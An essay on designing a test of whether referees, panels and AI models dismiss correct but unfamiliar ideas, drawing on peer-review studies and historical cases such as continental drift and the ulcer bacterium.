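# Testing whether evaluators dismiss correct unconventional ideas, using ideas once rejected and later accepted

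## What the test is and what it is for

Referees, funding panels and, increasingly, AI models decide which research ideas deserve further work, and some of them may turn down a correct idea because it is unfamiliar. One proposed way to measure this uses the history of ideas. A tester collects arguments that experts once rejected and later accepted, takes out the names and dates, mixes in arguments that looked about as good at the time but turned out wrong, and asks the evaluator for a verdict on each. An item might read like this fictional one:

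> Pear growers in a river valley are losing trees to a wilting disease. The accepted explanation is standing water around the roots. One investigator thinks a mite too small to see without a lens carries the disease from tree to tree. She reports that wilting spreads outward from single trees, and that trees on dry slopes die as often as those on the wet valley floor. She has not yet found the mite on a tree that later sickened. Should the growers pay for a trial of her idea?

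Suppose two evaluators judge a claim that mites carry the disease killing pear trees. The first rejects it because everybody who works with pears knows that wet roots kill them, and because a creature so small could not kill a grown tree. The second accepts that the claim is unproven but supports a trial, because poor drainage does not easily explain the deaths on dry slopes and a trial costs little. If mites do carry the disease, the first evaluator dismissed a correct idea without addressing the deaths on the slopes. If the cause is a soil fungus, the second evaluator was wrong to say yes. The tester can learn almost nothing about either evaluator from a single item, but might learn more from a pattern over many items.

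### Terms and outcomes

The *judge* (or evaluator) is the person, panel or AI model whose verdicts are being tested. A *vindicated idea* is one that competent contemporaries rejected or ignored and that later won acceptance on good grounds. This definition excludes ideas that everyone welcomed from the start, which cannot be used to test for resistance, and ideas that merely came back into fashion, since their return does not show that the people who rejected them were wrong. A *foil* is a plausible idea that turned out to be wrong, which the tester places beside the vindicated ones.

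Each item also has an *as-of date* and may include only evidence available by then, so the pear item may not mention a microscope photograph from ten years later. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models judge scientific ideas, follows the same rule. It gives the model a snapshot of the evidence from before a cutoff, in an offline environment, and scores its answers against later outcomes such as citations and awards.

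Every idea in the test was either right or wrong, and the judge either accepts or dismisses it:

| | Judge accepts it | Judge dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| **The idea was right** (vindicated idea) | correct acceptance | *false rejection* |
| **The idea was wrong** (foil) | *false acceptance* | correct rejection |

A judge can accept an idea without believing it. In the pear item, the judge decides whether to fund a trial, and could say yes while thinking the mite explanation unlikely. So the tester has to decide beforehand what question to ask and ask it the same way every time, or the columns of the table will mean different things for different items.

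Without the lower row, a judge who accepted everything would get a perfect score. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), a study of AI-written reviews, counts a paper as a "hit" if it is among the most cited in its field, which is a looser standard than being right. The study uses real papers for three of the four cells: hits that human reviewers had spotted, hits they had missed, and papers they had rated highly that never became hits.

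### Arguments without an answer key

The reason to build such a test is that some work can't be checked against an answer key. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith calls this work conceptual research, and defines it by how people evaluate it rather than by the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's relativity was a giant conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. In philosophy, speculation about the long-run future and parts of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), people judge arguments by thinking about them and debating them, and they don't learn the right answer in time to correct their views. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record at this kind of evaluation, and cites how wide and persistent their disagreements are.

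AI systems have begun to produce such work in quantity. Weinberg (2026), who edits a news site for philosophers, reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles and that some receive many AI-generated submissions. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, estimates from a sample of 11,954 philosophy papers that the share of text an AI detector flags has risen to around 12 percent this year. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a more ambitious effort, Pensatura, a working prototype that investigates sources, develops arguments and examines objections, so far on philosophical questions about AI research. It uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, on the arguments it can formalise. Lean can confirm that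 a conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody still has to judge whether the premises are true.

The stakes are highest where AI systems would do alignment research themselves. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such research is full of tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They mainly fear that people will accept safety assessments that look compelling but are wrong. They also say that whole scientific fields have made the opposite error of rejecting well-supported ideas, but the example they develop, nineteenth-century physicists' belief in a luminiferous aether, shows a field holding on to a wrong idea.

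False rejection deserves separate attention because Bowkis and colleagues also expect that solutions for very capable AI may rest on concepts foreign to human thinking. A correct argument based on such concepts would look strange. An overseer who responds to the warning about compelling errors by demanding more before approving anything will probably reject more correct arguments along with the wrong ones.

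The loss from dismissing a correct idea is also hard to notice. When a field accepts a wrong idea, people build on it and eventually something fails, but nobody builds on a dismissed idea, so no such failure reveals the mistake. Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1912, and according to *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011), an essay on why scientific ideas succeed, further support came in the 1960s, when plate tectonics took shape. Geologists took about half a century to discover their mistake. Ideas dismissed when an AI offers them could be even harder to recover, because a system that learns from its overseers' approval may learn to stop offering the kind of argument they dismiss. Having another AI model read the arguments first may not solve this, since automated judges often lean towards conventional ideas, according to *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They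 See One?* (2026).

Some quick dismissals have respectable reasons. Strohmaier (2026) observes in *AI for Philosophy* that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that expert human authorship is itself evidence that a view is worth thinking about, and would be even if a language model had produced exactly the same text. Rejecting AI-written work for this reason seems a sensible way to ration reading time, but a reader who does so will miss any good arguments the machines produce and never learn how much they missed. The items in the historical test carry no author, so the test measures how the judge treats the argument alone and does not measure bias against AI authorship.

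Asking today's experts which arguments are good would be easier, and researchers have built tests that way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores AI models on pairs of AI safety proposals by their agreement with experienced researchers, using only pairs with high agreement among those researchers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) also uses expert ratings to grade how models judge philosophical arguments. This is reasonable when no better standard is available, but if the experts share a blind spot, the answer key will contain their mistakes, and a model that avoids those mistakes will lose marks.

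*Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by Evans on language models trained only on old text, lists three sources of gold-standard examples: living people's ratings, algorithms that compute the right answer, and historical data. No algorithm can grade most conceptual arguments, and living people's judgement is in doubt here. That leaves the historical record, where the outcome of at least some disputes is now clear. Bowkis and colleagues and Carlsmith similarly suggest testing oversight methods on finished research that the AI has not seen, to learn whether people with AI help can reach the right answer. The test for resistance is narrower and checks whether a judge will dismiss a right answer because its form is unfamiliar.

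### What resistance to novelty is not

A false rejection can have several causes. One is resistance to novelty, where the judge marks an idea down because it is unfamiliar.

Some judges turn down most ideas. Suppose that referees Ann and Bob each dismiss 14 of 20 vindicated ideas. Ann also dismisses 14 of 20 sound, ordinary ideas, while Bob dismisses only 4 of those. Ann has a high *threshold* (the strength an idea must seem to have before she accepts it), whereas Bob resists unfamiliar ideas. A tester cannot tell the two apart using the vindicated ideas alone, and adding equally strange foils may not help, because Bob is likely to dismiss those as well. A tester who wants to measure resistance as well as error therefore needs a baseline of familiar ideas with comparable support.

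*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited novelty checks, the filters AI research systems use to discard unoriginal proposals. The checks that rejected the most copied work also tended to reject the most ideas that human researchers later carried out, so they seem to have simply been stricter.

A judge may also fail to follow the argument. In transcripts of researchers discussing their disagreements about proposals, Baig and colleagues found substantive disputes about whether a technique would work, but also cases where one person had initially misread the text. Someone who misreads an argument and dismisses it has judged a different argument. Bowkis and colleagues raise the more serious possibility of arguments that no human can follow. The tester can catch many of these failures by asking the judge to restate the idea before giving a verdict, although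 this may also make the judge read more carefully than they would at work.

Reasonable doubt is harder to separate out. Wegener had noticed that geological features along the coastlines of separated continents fit together, but he had no plausible mechanism for moving a continent. *The Anna Karenina principle* gives this as the reason he found little support at first. A geologist who called drift unproven in 1915 was reading the evidence fairly, even though the continents do move. The same answer was much less fair once seismology had shown that the boundaries of the proposed plates coincide with known earthquake zones. The same idea can therefore make two quite different test items, depending on the date from which the evaluator is asked to judge it.

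The table would still count a dismissal of Wegener's idea in 1915 as a false rejection, because it records only how the idea turned out. Whether the judge was also at fault depends on the evidence in the item and on the question asked. It was fair to call Wegener's idea unproved, but it is harder to defend calling it not worth a geologist's time.

### The steps, and what exists so far

The tester first chooses the vindicated ideas, checking that competent people rejected each one and that it was later accepted on good grounds. The tester then chooses wrong ideas to serve as foils, matching them to the vindicated ideas in field, period and apparent strength so that the judge can tell them apart only by merit. Next, the tester rewrites every item in one plain style, without names, dates, later vocabulary or evidence from after the as-of date. A judge who still recognises drifting continents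 as Wegener's idea is remembering the verdict on it instead of assessing it. To limit this problem, the tester can use obscure cases and ask, after each verdict, whether the judge knew the idea or how it fared. The judge sees the items in mixed order and gives a verdict and a reason for each. Finally, the tester scores separately how well the judge tells right ideas from wrong ones (*discrimination*) and how strong a case the judge requires before accepting an idea.

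No one seems to have run the full test. Eleven searches of preprints and the web on December 6, 2026, found no test that combines vindicated ideas presented without attribution, matched foils and a measure of resistance, but they did find several tests with some of these parts. The searches relied mostly on titles and short extracts, and could have missed a test with an unexpected name.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) presents an AI reviewer that gave higher scores than human reviewers had to some papers that conferences rejected and that later drew many citations. These papers have the history of rejection the test needs, but the resistance they met was mild. One of them, on compressing language models, was rejected by the ICLR conference in 2024, then accepted at another conference, ACL, and has 288 citations. Wegener's theory of continental drift took longer to be accepted. *Do LLMs Know a Good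 Hypothesis When They See One?* uses something close to foils, since a model has to pick the hypothesis that experts actually pursued from among plausible alternatives. But experts often pursue wrong hypotheses, and the "correct" option in this test is never an idea they rejected.

The most similar test is probably the audit by Liu and colleagues. They disguise published papers at four levels, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring from a different theoretical starting point, and use them alongside 400 ideas written by a language model. Each idea qualified because later papers established at least one of its contributions and the earlier papers used for comparison had established none. The ideas therefore have no history of rejection by experts. The disguised papers test whether a judge notices copying, whereas a foil would test whether a judge notices error.

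Other projects use the past to test whether AI systems can come up with ideas themselves. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) has AI systems generate research questions from literature published before a cutoff date, and scores the questions by how researchers treated them in later literature. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether an AI system can rediscover known breakthroughs by itself. An evaluator has less to do, because someone else has already had the idea and the evaluator only has to avoid dismissing it.

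## How often human reviewers reject good new work

To decide how many items a test needs, a tester needs a rough idea of how strongly reviewers resist novelty. If experts dismissed nearly every correct but unfamiliar idea, a dozen items might be enough to show it, but the ordinary randomness of reviewing could easily hide a small extra penalty. Nobody seems to have measured the rate directly, because that would take a large set of ideas that turned out right and a full record of reviewers' first opinions of them. Researchers have instead collected famous rejections, tracked how often rejected manuscripts were later cited, and compared reviewers' scores for more and less novel work. Their findings are mixed.

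### Famous rejections

In a 1961 article in *Science*, Bernard Barber examined scientists' own resistance to discovery, which he thought had received less scrutiny than resistance from religion or ideology. Juan Miguel Campanario later collected cases in which journals rejected work that went on to win a Nobel Prize.

Gans and Shepherd (1994), in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, asked leading economists to describe times when journals rejected their articles, and received more than sixty essays from a group that included fifteen Nobel Prize winners. Most of these economists had faced rejection, often frequently, and many of the rejected papers later became classics. Klein (2010) recalls some of them in *Before They Were Famous*. Three journals turned down George Akerlof's "Market for Lemons", about markets in which sellers know more than buyers, before a fourth published it in 1970. The *American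 Economic Review* rejected a 1972 paper by Robert Lucas on expectations and money because it was too mathematical.

These cases prove that competent reviewers sometimes reject excellent work, and the complaint about Lucas's mathematics does look like a reaction to an unfamiliar form. But they don't show how often this happens. Estimating that would also require counting the classics that the first journal accepted at once and the forgettable papers by the same authors that journals rejected. If journals reject most of what even leading economists submit, they will reject classics along with other papers. Any test set drawn from such collections lacks the same counts.

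### Following rejected manuscripts

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the journals rejected all but 62. Editors rejected more than 700 of the manuscripts at least once without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, and the researchers estimated their quality from citations.

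On average, the editors and reviewers judged well. Papers that reviewers scored lower later received fewer citations, and desk-rejected papers received fewer than those sent to reviewers. But the three journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, roughly the top 2 percent of those eventually published, and desk-rejected 12 of them.

The 14 rejections sound worse than they are. The three journals accepted only 62 of the roughly 800 manuscripts that were eventually published. Choosing 62 at random would have picked about one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed all of them about a third of the time. The journals therefore did no better than chance on the top 14, but with so few papers, a somewhat skilled and slightly unlucky editor might have done the same. Also, a much-cited medical paper isn't necessarily unconventional, and the researchers acknowledge that the journals may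 have rejected some manuscripts because they suited a specialist journal better.

In other cohorts, accepted papers were also cited more on average. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports a mean of 8.1 citations over three years for articles the journal accepted, against 5.2 for all submissions. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that articles in a journal of social simulation averaged 34 citations, while manuscripts it rejected that were later published in other journals averaged about 14.

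Part of such a gap could come from the rejection itself, since a paper in a less visible journal will probably find fewer readers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* partly controls for this by comparing each rejected manuscript with the other papers in the journal that published it. The rejected manuscripts still gained only about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper there, so reviewers and editors evidently detect something that other scientists value.

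Citation counts may be least reliable for novel papers, which matter most here. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that novel papers are less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first years after publication, and that their citations vary more. Novel papers also get significantly more citations from outside their own field than other papers do, but not from within it. A three-year count like the one at the general medicine journal would therefore miss some of the good novel work the journal had rejected.

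The same researchers found that novel papers appear in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's recent articles get cited), other things being equal. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) reports their view that peer evaluators are often too cautious about such work. That is plausible, but published papers alone can't establish it, because higher-impact journals may have rejected the novel papers, or their authors may have expected rejection and never submitted them there. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), which covers about 700,000 publications, reports that journals take longer to handle more novel papers. The delay could come from reluctance, or from reviewers needing more time to check unfamiliar work.

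A much larger cohort comes from the AI conference ICLR, which publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to test whether reviewers had given higher scores to papers that later changed the direction of research. Huang trained a model on chains of citations and used it to measure how far the work that followed each paper lay from the work the paper had built on. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with this distance, which was the same on average for accepted and rejected papers. Reviewers also tended to underrate papers that connected separate topics.

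The measure's lack of correlation with reviewers' scores may not be strong evidence that reviewers cannot see what will matter, because the measure itself may miss important papers. It ranked one of the conference's best-paper winners, on a method for generating images, at about the 26th percentile because the work that followed it stayed close to what came before. Reviewers did have some success at predicting plain citation counts, since papers they narrowly rejected were later cited more than papers they clearly rejected. Huang cautiously suggests that conferences select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit, which may have little to do with long-run influence.

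### Testing reviewers directly

None of these cohorts shows whether a paper's novelty caused its rejection. Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) came closer by sending reviewers two versions of a paper that differed only in the remedy tested. As Watts describes in *Times Higher Education*, the paper reported a fictitious trial of an appetite suppressant. The remedy was hydroxycitrate, which stood for orthodox medicine, in half the copies and homeopathic sulphur in the other half. Garrow edited a nutrition journal and sent the copies out on its headed paper, so the reviewers believed they had a real submission. One of them grew suspicious after learning that colleagues had nearly the same paper.

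Reviewers rated the homeopathic version significantly lower for importance, on a scale that began at "trivial even if true". The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the eight more specific ratings, which covered matters such as methodology and reliability. Watts suggests that the reviewers had found no particular fault and followed a gut dislike. Garrow was more surprised by how small the gap in importance was, and thought that a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of being accepted by an orthodox journal.

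Because the two versions differed only in the remedy, the remedy must explain the lower rating. But the lower rating may not have been a mistake. Most scientists have strong reasons to doubt that homeopathic sulphur suppresses appetite, and a reviewer could fairly think that one more trial of it matters less. So the experiment measures a penalty for an unconventional treatment, but provides little evidence about how reviewers treat unconventional ideas that are right. A tester could still learn from it to watch for judges whose overall verdict is harsher than their specific criticisms support.

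In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how evaluators scored real proposals before anyone had done the research. They worked with a US medical school that was inviting short proposals on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which gave 2,130 scores. The researchers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

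To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about twelve on average. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of the possible pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. A proposal that linked a common disease to a process nobody had studied alongside it would score higher than one to treat the disease with its usual drug.

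More novel proposals received lower scores on average, with the penalty falling mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. A straight-line estimate, with controls for the author's record, the topic and the proposal's format, put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, but this is misleading because scores did not fall steadily as novelty increased.

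Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal, but could not randomise how novel it was. They had data for their controls only on proposals from inside the university. There were at most 72 of these, so the most novel fifth probably contained about a dozen. The researchers also did not know which proposals were good. They argue that evaluators misread ideas outside their own knowledge, but concede that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average.

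In Boudreau and colleagues' firmest result, evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness must have caused the difference. They think that specialists notice more faults. In a test, a panel of specialists could therefore dismiss more ideas that were later accepted than a panel of outsiders would, even if neither panel was biased against novelty.

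### The journals that favoured novelty

The most substantial evidence against a general bias comes from a study of 49 journals. In *Is novel research worth doing*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) start with Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, which *Nature* rejected as "too removed from reality", and ask whether such mistakes are systematic. They analysed review files from two publishers for 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals.

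The study measured novelty from each manuscript's list of references. For every pair of journals in the list, it compared how often other papers cited the two together with how often this would happen if citations fell at random. A pair cited together less often than expected by chance is atypical. A manuscript's novelty score depends on its most unusual pairs, and its conventionality score on its typical pair. A paper can score high on both if it adds a few surprising sources to an otherwise ordinary list.

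The journals accepted 32 percent of these manuscripts. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (95 percent confidence interval, 3.3 to 8.6 points), and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. *Cell*, however, accepted conventional papers less often than unconventional ones.

Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. At the journals where reviewers' recommendations were available, they were not strongly related to novelty, though reviewers at the physics journals were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel papers than the least novel. Editors at *Cell* accepted the most novel fifth of papers 18 points more often than the least novel, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about both. Reviewers also did not disagree more about novel papers than about others, which counts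 against the theory that novel papers fail because they divide reviewers and selective journals want everyone to approve.

The reviewers' near-neutrality is probably more relevant to a test of judges than the editors' enthusiasm, because an editor wants papers that people will read and cite, and may choose a surprising one without thinking it more likely to be true.

Missing papers are the main weakness. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version of most manuscripts to calculate novelty, and at *Cell* they could not trace 46 percent of the rejected submissions, against 5 percent of the accepted ones. If rejected novel papers are more likely to be missing than other rejected papers, the remaining data make journals look more favorable to novelty than they were. The researchers had the original files for some *Cell* submissions, and among these, too, more novel papers were more likely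 to be accepted. This answers the concern that authors changed their references during review, but it may not show what happened to papers that were never published.

### How the findings could fit together

Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier work reached the opposite conclusion. Case studies focus on failures of review. If novel proposals are weaker on average at the grant stage, reviewers in grant competitions may seem to dislike new ideas when they actually dislike weak proposals. Cognitive biases could also be stronger early on, when evaluators know least.

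They find a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom most persuasive. In this model, reviewers value ideas that they doubt at first but come to believe. A grant applicant has no results yet to overcome that doubt, so even an unbiased reviewer will often reject the proposal. Once the research is done, the results can persuade the same reviewer, who then sees the surprise as a reason to publish. Boudreau's evaluators read proposals and Teplitskiy's read finished papers, so the model predicts the direction of both findings.

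If the model is right, even an unbiased judge may reject a test item like the mite theory of the dying pear trees because, as with a grant proposal, nobody has tested it yet. As with continental drift, the same rejection would be harder to excuse with a later as-of date.

The novel papers that *Cell* receives may be stronger than its ordinary ones, because an unusual project has often survived its author's doubts and a funding panel before it reaches a journal. Researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. If the novel papers are stronger, equal treatment would hide some bias, because they should have done better. Teplitskiy and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing papers with similar reviews, but reviews aren't a neutral measure of quality if reviewers undervalue novelty.

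The measures of novelty also differ, and neither quite identifies the papers that a test for resistance needs, because both look for unusual combinations, either of keywords or of cited journals. A paper arguing that a field's accepted theory is wrong might use the field's usual keywords and cite its usual journals. The investigator with the mite theory would cite the same work on pear diseases as everybody else, so the paper could easily count as conventional. Meanwhile, a routine study that borrows a statistical method from another field could count as novel, though nobody would resist it.

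The large premium for conventionality may partly reconcile the findings. Reviewers and editors may welcome a new element when the rest of the work is familiar, but struggle when little of it is. Similarly, Boudreau found that scores rose with a little novelty and fell with a lot. If this explanation is right, reviewers and editors would resist a surprising claim in standard form less than an argument that requires new concepts to understand, though neither study tested that comparison.

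### How much is chance

Reviewers also reject good work for no systematic reason. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a major AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other (49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021).

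Huang gives the 2014 result in another form, as inconsistent decisions on 25.9 percent of 166 papers, or 43 papers. For those to make up about half of all acceptances, each committee must have accepted 43 or 44 papers, with about 22 accepted by both and 101 by neither. Committees choosing the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on about 64. The committees therefore agreed more often than random selection would produce, but a paper accepted by one had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

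With this much chance involved, the famous rejections could have happened without any bias against new ideas. If every journal gave a first-rate economics paper a 50 percent chance of acceptance, regardless of its novelty, one such paper in eight would still be rejected three times in a row, as Akerlof's was. Longer runs of rejections could easily happen at more selective journals, since the three medical journals accepted only about 6 percent of their manuscripts. An experiment that resubmits published papers under unknown names has the same problem, because a paper rejected the second time may just have been unlucky.

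*Noise* is the part of a verdict that would change if another equally competent reviewer read the same item, or the same reviewer read it on another day. It affects familiar and unfamiliar ideas alike, whereas resistance to novelty systematically lowers verdicts on unfamiliar ones. Averaging the scores of many reviewers removes much of the noise, but as Boudreau and colleagues point out, it does not remove a bias that the reviewers share.

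In their data, differences between proposals explained 26 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers explained 19 percent. Much of the rest came from how a particular reviewer reacted to a particular proposal, or from chance. Reviewers also differ in the reasons they give. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers and found that one human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points another had made.

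A tester needs the baseline of familiar ideas to account for chance as well as strictness. Suppose a judge dismisses half of the sound, familiar ideas by chance and 60 percent of the sound, unfamiliar ones. Only the extra ten points are evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ideas. With 20 ideas of each kind, that would typically mean 10 dismissals against 12, and luck alone often produces a difference that large. Even with more than 27,000 manuscripts, Teplitskiy and colleagues could only narrow their estimate of about six points to a range of three to nine. A test with a few dozen ideas could detect only resistance that produces a difference far larger than six points.

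## Choosing ideas that were rejected and later accepted

When a test has only a few dozen ideas, one bad choice can noticeably change the result. The candidates that come to mind first are usually famous, and stories of famous rejections tend to become exaggerated as people retell them. Whoever chooses the ideas therefore needs a selection rule precise enough that a second person, working alone from the same candidates, would choose nearly the same ones.

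### An entry rule

An idea enters the test only if the compiler can put four things in a file:

1. A dated text that argues for the idea, with one sentence stating the exact claim that judges will assess.
2. At least two documents from the period in which people competent in the field reject that claim or knowingly set it aside.
3. A later document, such as a textbook or an official review, showing that the field came to accept the same claim.
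4. The grounds for that acceptance.

A single rejection may be bad luck. In the NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers and sometimes reached different decisions. The compiler therefore needs a second rejection for each idea. Evidence of both should date from when they happened, because people who describe their old disbelief after changing their minds may exaggerate it. The compiler should also check that the exact claim that was rejected is the one later accepted, because fields often accept part of an old theory and discard the rest.

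The possible grounds for acceptance, from strongest to weakest, are:

| Grounds | What they show | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The claim follows from its premises | A premise may be false |
| An experiment or observation that could have gone the other way | The world behaves as the claim predicts | Another explanation may predict the same thing |
| Agreement among experts | Informed people find the case convincing | They may share a blind spot |
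| Citations | Other researchers found the work useful, or worth attacking | Wrong papers attract citations too |

A proof from accepted premises or a successful experiment is enough by itself. Agreement is enough only if the compiler can trace it to such a proof or experiment, which will exclude many philosophical ideas. Citations alone are never enough. Both compilers should apply the rule before any judge sees an item, and drop the ideas they disagree about.

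### Continental drift

Wegener had several kinds of evidence. Similar fossils and matching rocks are found on continents that an ocean now separates, the coastlines roughly fit together, and some temperate regions contain fossils and deposits typical of much colder places. Geologists had explained the fossils by supposing that land once connected the continents and later sank. But as the historian Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*, measurements of gravity had shown that mountains float on denser material, a principle called isostasy, so a continent could not simply sink and become ocean floor. Wegener proposed instead that the continents themselves had once been joined and had moved apart horizontally.

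Written rejections are easy to find. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes Lake's 1922 review in the *Geological Magazine*, which complained that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) reports that in 1928 the Chicago geologist Rollin Chamberlin quoted a colleague as saying that believing Wegener would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again. The colleague's remark sounds like resistance to novelty, although a theory that contradicts seventy years of findings does deserve a harder look.

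The rejection of continental drift was less widespread than people often assume. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) reports that opinions in Germany ranged from violent rejection to active acceptance. The compiler should therefore record that American geologists largely rejected drift in the 1920s and 1930s, not that geologists everywhere did.

Wegener wrongly attributed continental drift to tidal forces, a force pushing land away from the poles, and forces from the Earth's rotation. Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* describes how easily the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that such forces were far too weak. In 1924 Jeffreys also argued from earthquake data that the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, was too stiff to let the crust move. An evaluator who rejects Wegener's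 tidal forces is right, so the test has to use a claim something like "the continents have changed position relative to one another". This claim is still a simplification, because in modern geology larger plates move and carry the continents along.

*The Anna Karenina principle* attributes the poor reception of continental drift to its lack of a mechanism. Oreskes says this explanation is false, because geologists debated several mechanisms in the 1920s. John Joly suggested that heat from radioactivity periodically melted the layer under the continents and freed them to move. Arthur Holmes proposed that the same heat drives slow currents in the mantle, which rise at the mid-ocean ridges, sink at the ocean trenches and drag the continents along. Holmes also answered Jeffreys by arguing that a material can be rigid during an earthquake and still flow over millions of years. Many geologists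 thought Holmes had found the cause, but American opposition continued.

Oreskes traces that opposition to three commitments that American geologists already held. They believed that scientists should weigh several hypotheses against each other, and thought Wegener had started from his conclusion. They used a version of isostasy that predicted gravity across the United States very accurately but seemed incompatible with drift. They also interpreted the past by assuming that it resembled the present, and drift made that assumption less safe. In 1933 two geologists proposed that fixed continents had been connected by narrow land bridges that rose and later subsided. Nobody had any evidence for the bridges apart from the fossils they were meant to explain, but the idea won wide acceptance.

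The debate reopened in the 1950s, when British geophysicists found that rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles, and comparisons between India and Australia suggested that continents move. Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of currents, proposing that new sea floor forms at the ridges and spreads outward. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so if Hess was right, the sea floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. By 1966 researchers had confirmed the stripes. This was a good reason to accept the theory, because the stripes could easily have been absent.

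Whether the rejection was a mistake on the evidence of the day is a separate question. Fano and Macchia tried to answer it for the early 1930s with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They began with a probability of only 0.05, because drift was so speculative, and estimated how likely each kind of evidence would be if drift were true and if it were false. For ancient climates, fossils and matching rocks they chose 0.9 and 0.1, which multiplies the odds by nine each time. The fit of the coastlines could be chance, so they gave it 0.9 and 0.4. Two considerations counted against drift: nobody had measured a continent moving (0.1 and 0.9), and the American version of isostasy worked well (0.4 and 0.9). The calculation is:

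odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 9 × 9 × 9 × 2.25 × (1/9) × (4/9) ≈ 4.3

This is a probability of 0.81. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting continental drift was not rational and that geologists should at least have pursued it.

The figure depends heavily on their estimates. A geologist who believed in land bridges would have found the fossils less surprising even if the continents had never moved. If the 0.1 for fossils becomes 0.5, the probability falls to 0.46. The multiplication also treats the kinds of evidence as independent, although the evidence for ancient climates consists partly of fossils. So a fair-minded geologist could probably have doubted drift in 1930, but even one who gave it a one in ten chance had good reason to want more work on it. Chester Longwell wrote in 1926 that drift promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas", as Oreskes notes, although he still complained in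 1968 that its supporters had been right for the wrong reasons.

### The ulcer bacterium

The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or the gut just below it. In the popular story, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered this in the early 1980s, and the medical establishment refused to listen until Marshall drank the bacteria himself. Weintraub (2010) tells this story in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, describing a medical elite that "didn't want to hear otherwise". Marshall actually developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and not an ulcer as Weintraub's title says. The gastritis cleared up without treatment, according to Thagard (1997) in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*.

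Thagard, a philosopher of science, separates claims that are combined in the popular story about bacteria and ulcers. One claim was that an unknown species of bacteria lives in the human stomach. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there, but other researchers could see the bacteria under a microscope and grow them, and bacteriologists soon agreed. The claim that these bacteria cause ulcers met much more resistance from gastroenterologists.

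Some of that resistance is well documented. In 1983 Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which rejected it but accepted 59 of the 67 reports it received. Other evidence is weaker because it was published years later. The infectious disease specialist Martin Blaser thought a talk Marshall gave that year was preposterous, and the cancer researcher David Forman considered his claims "totally crazy". These remarks appeared in 1993 and 1995, after both men had changed their minds. Forman had also thought the hypothesis worth disproving, so he took it seriously enough to test.

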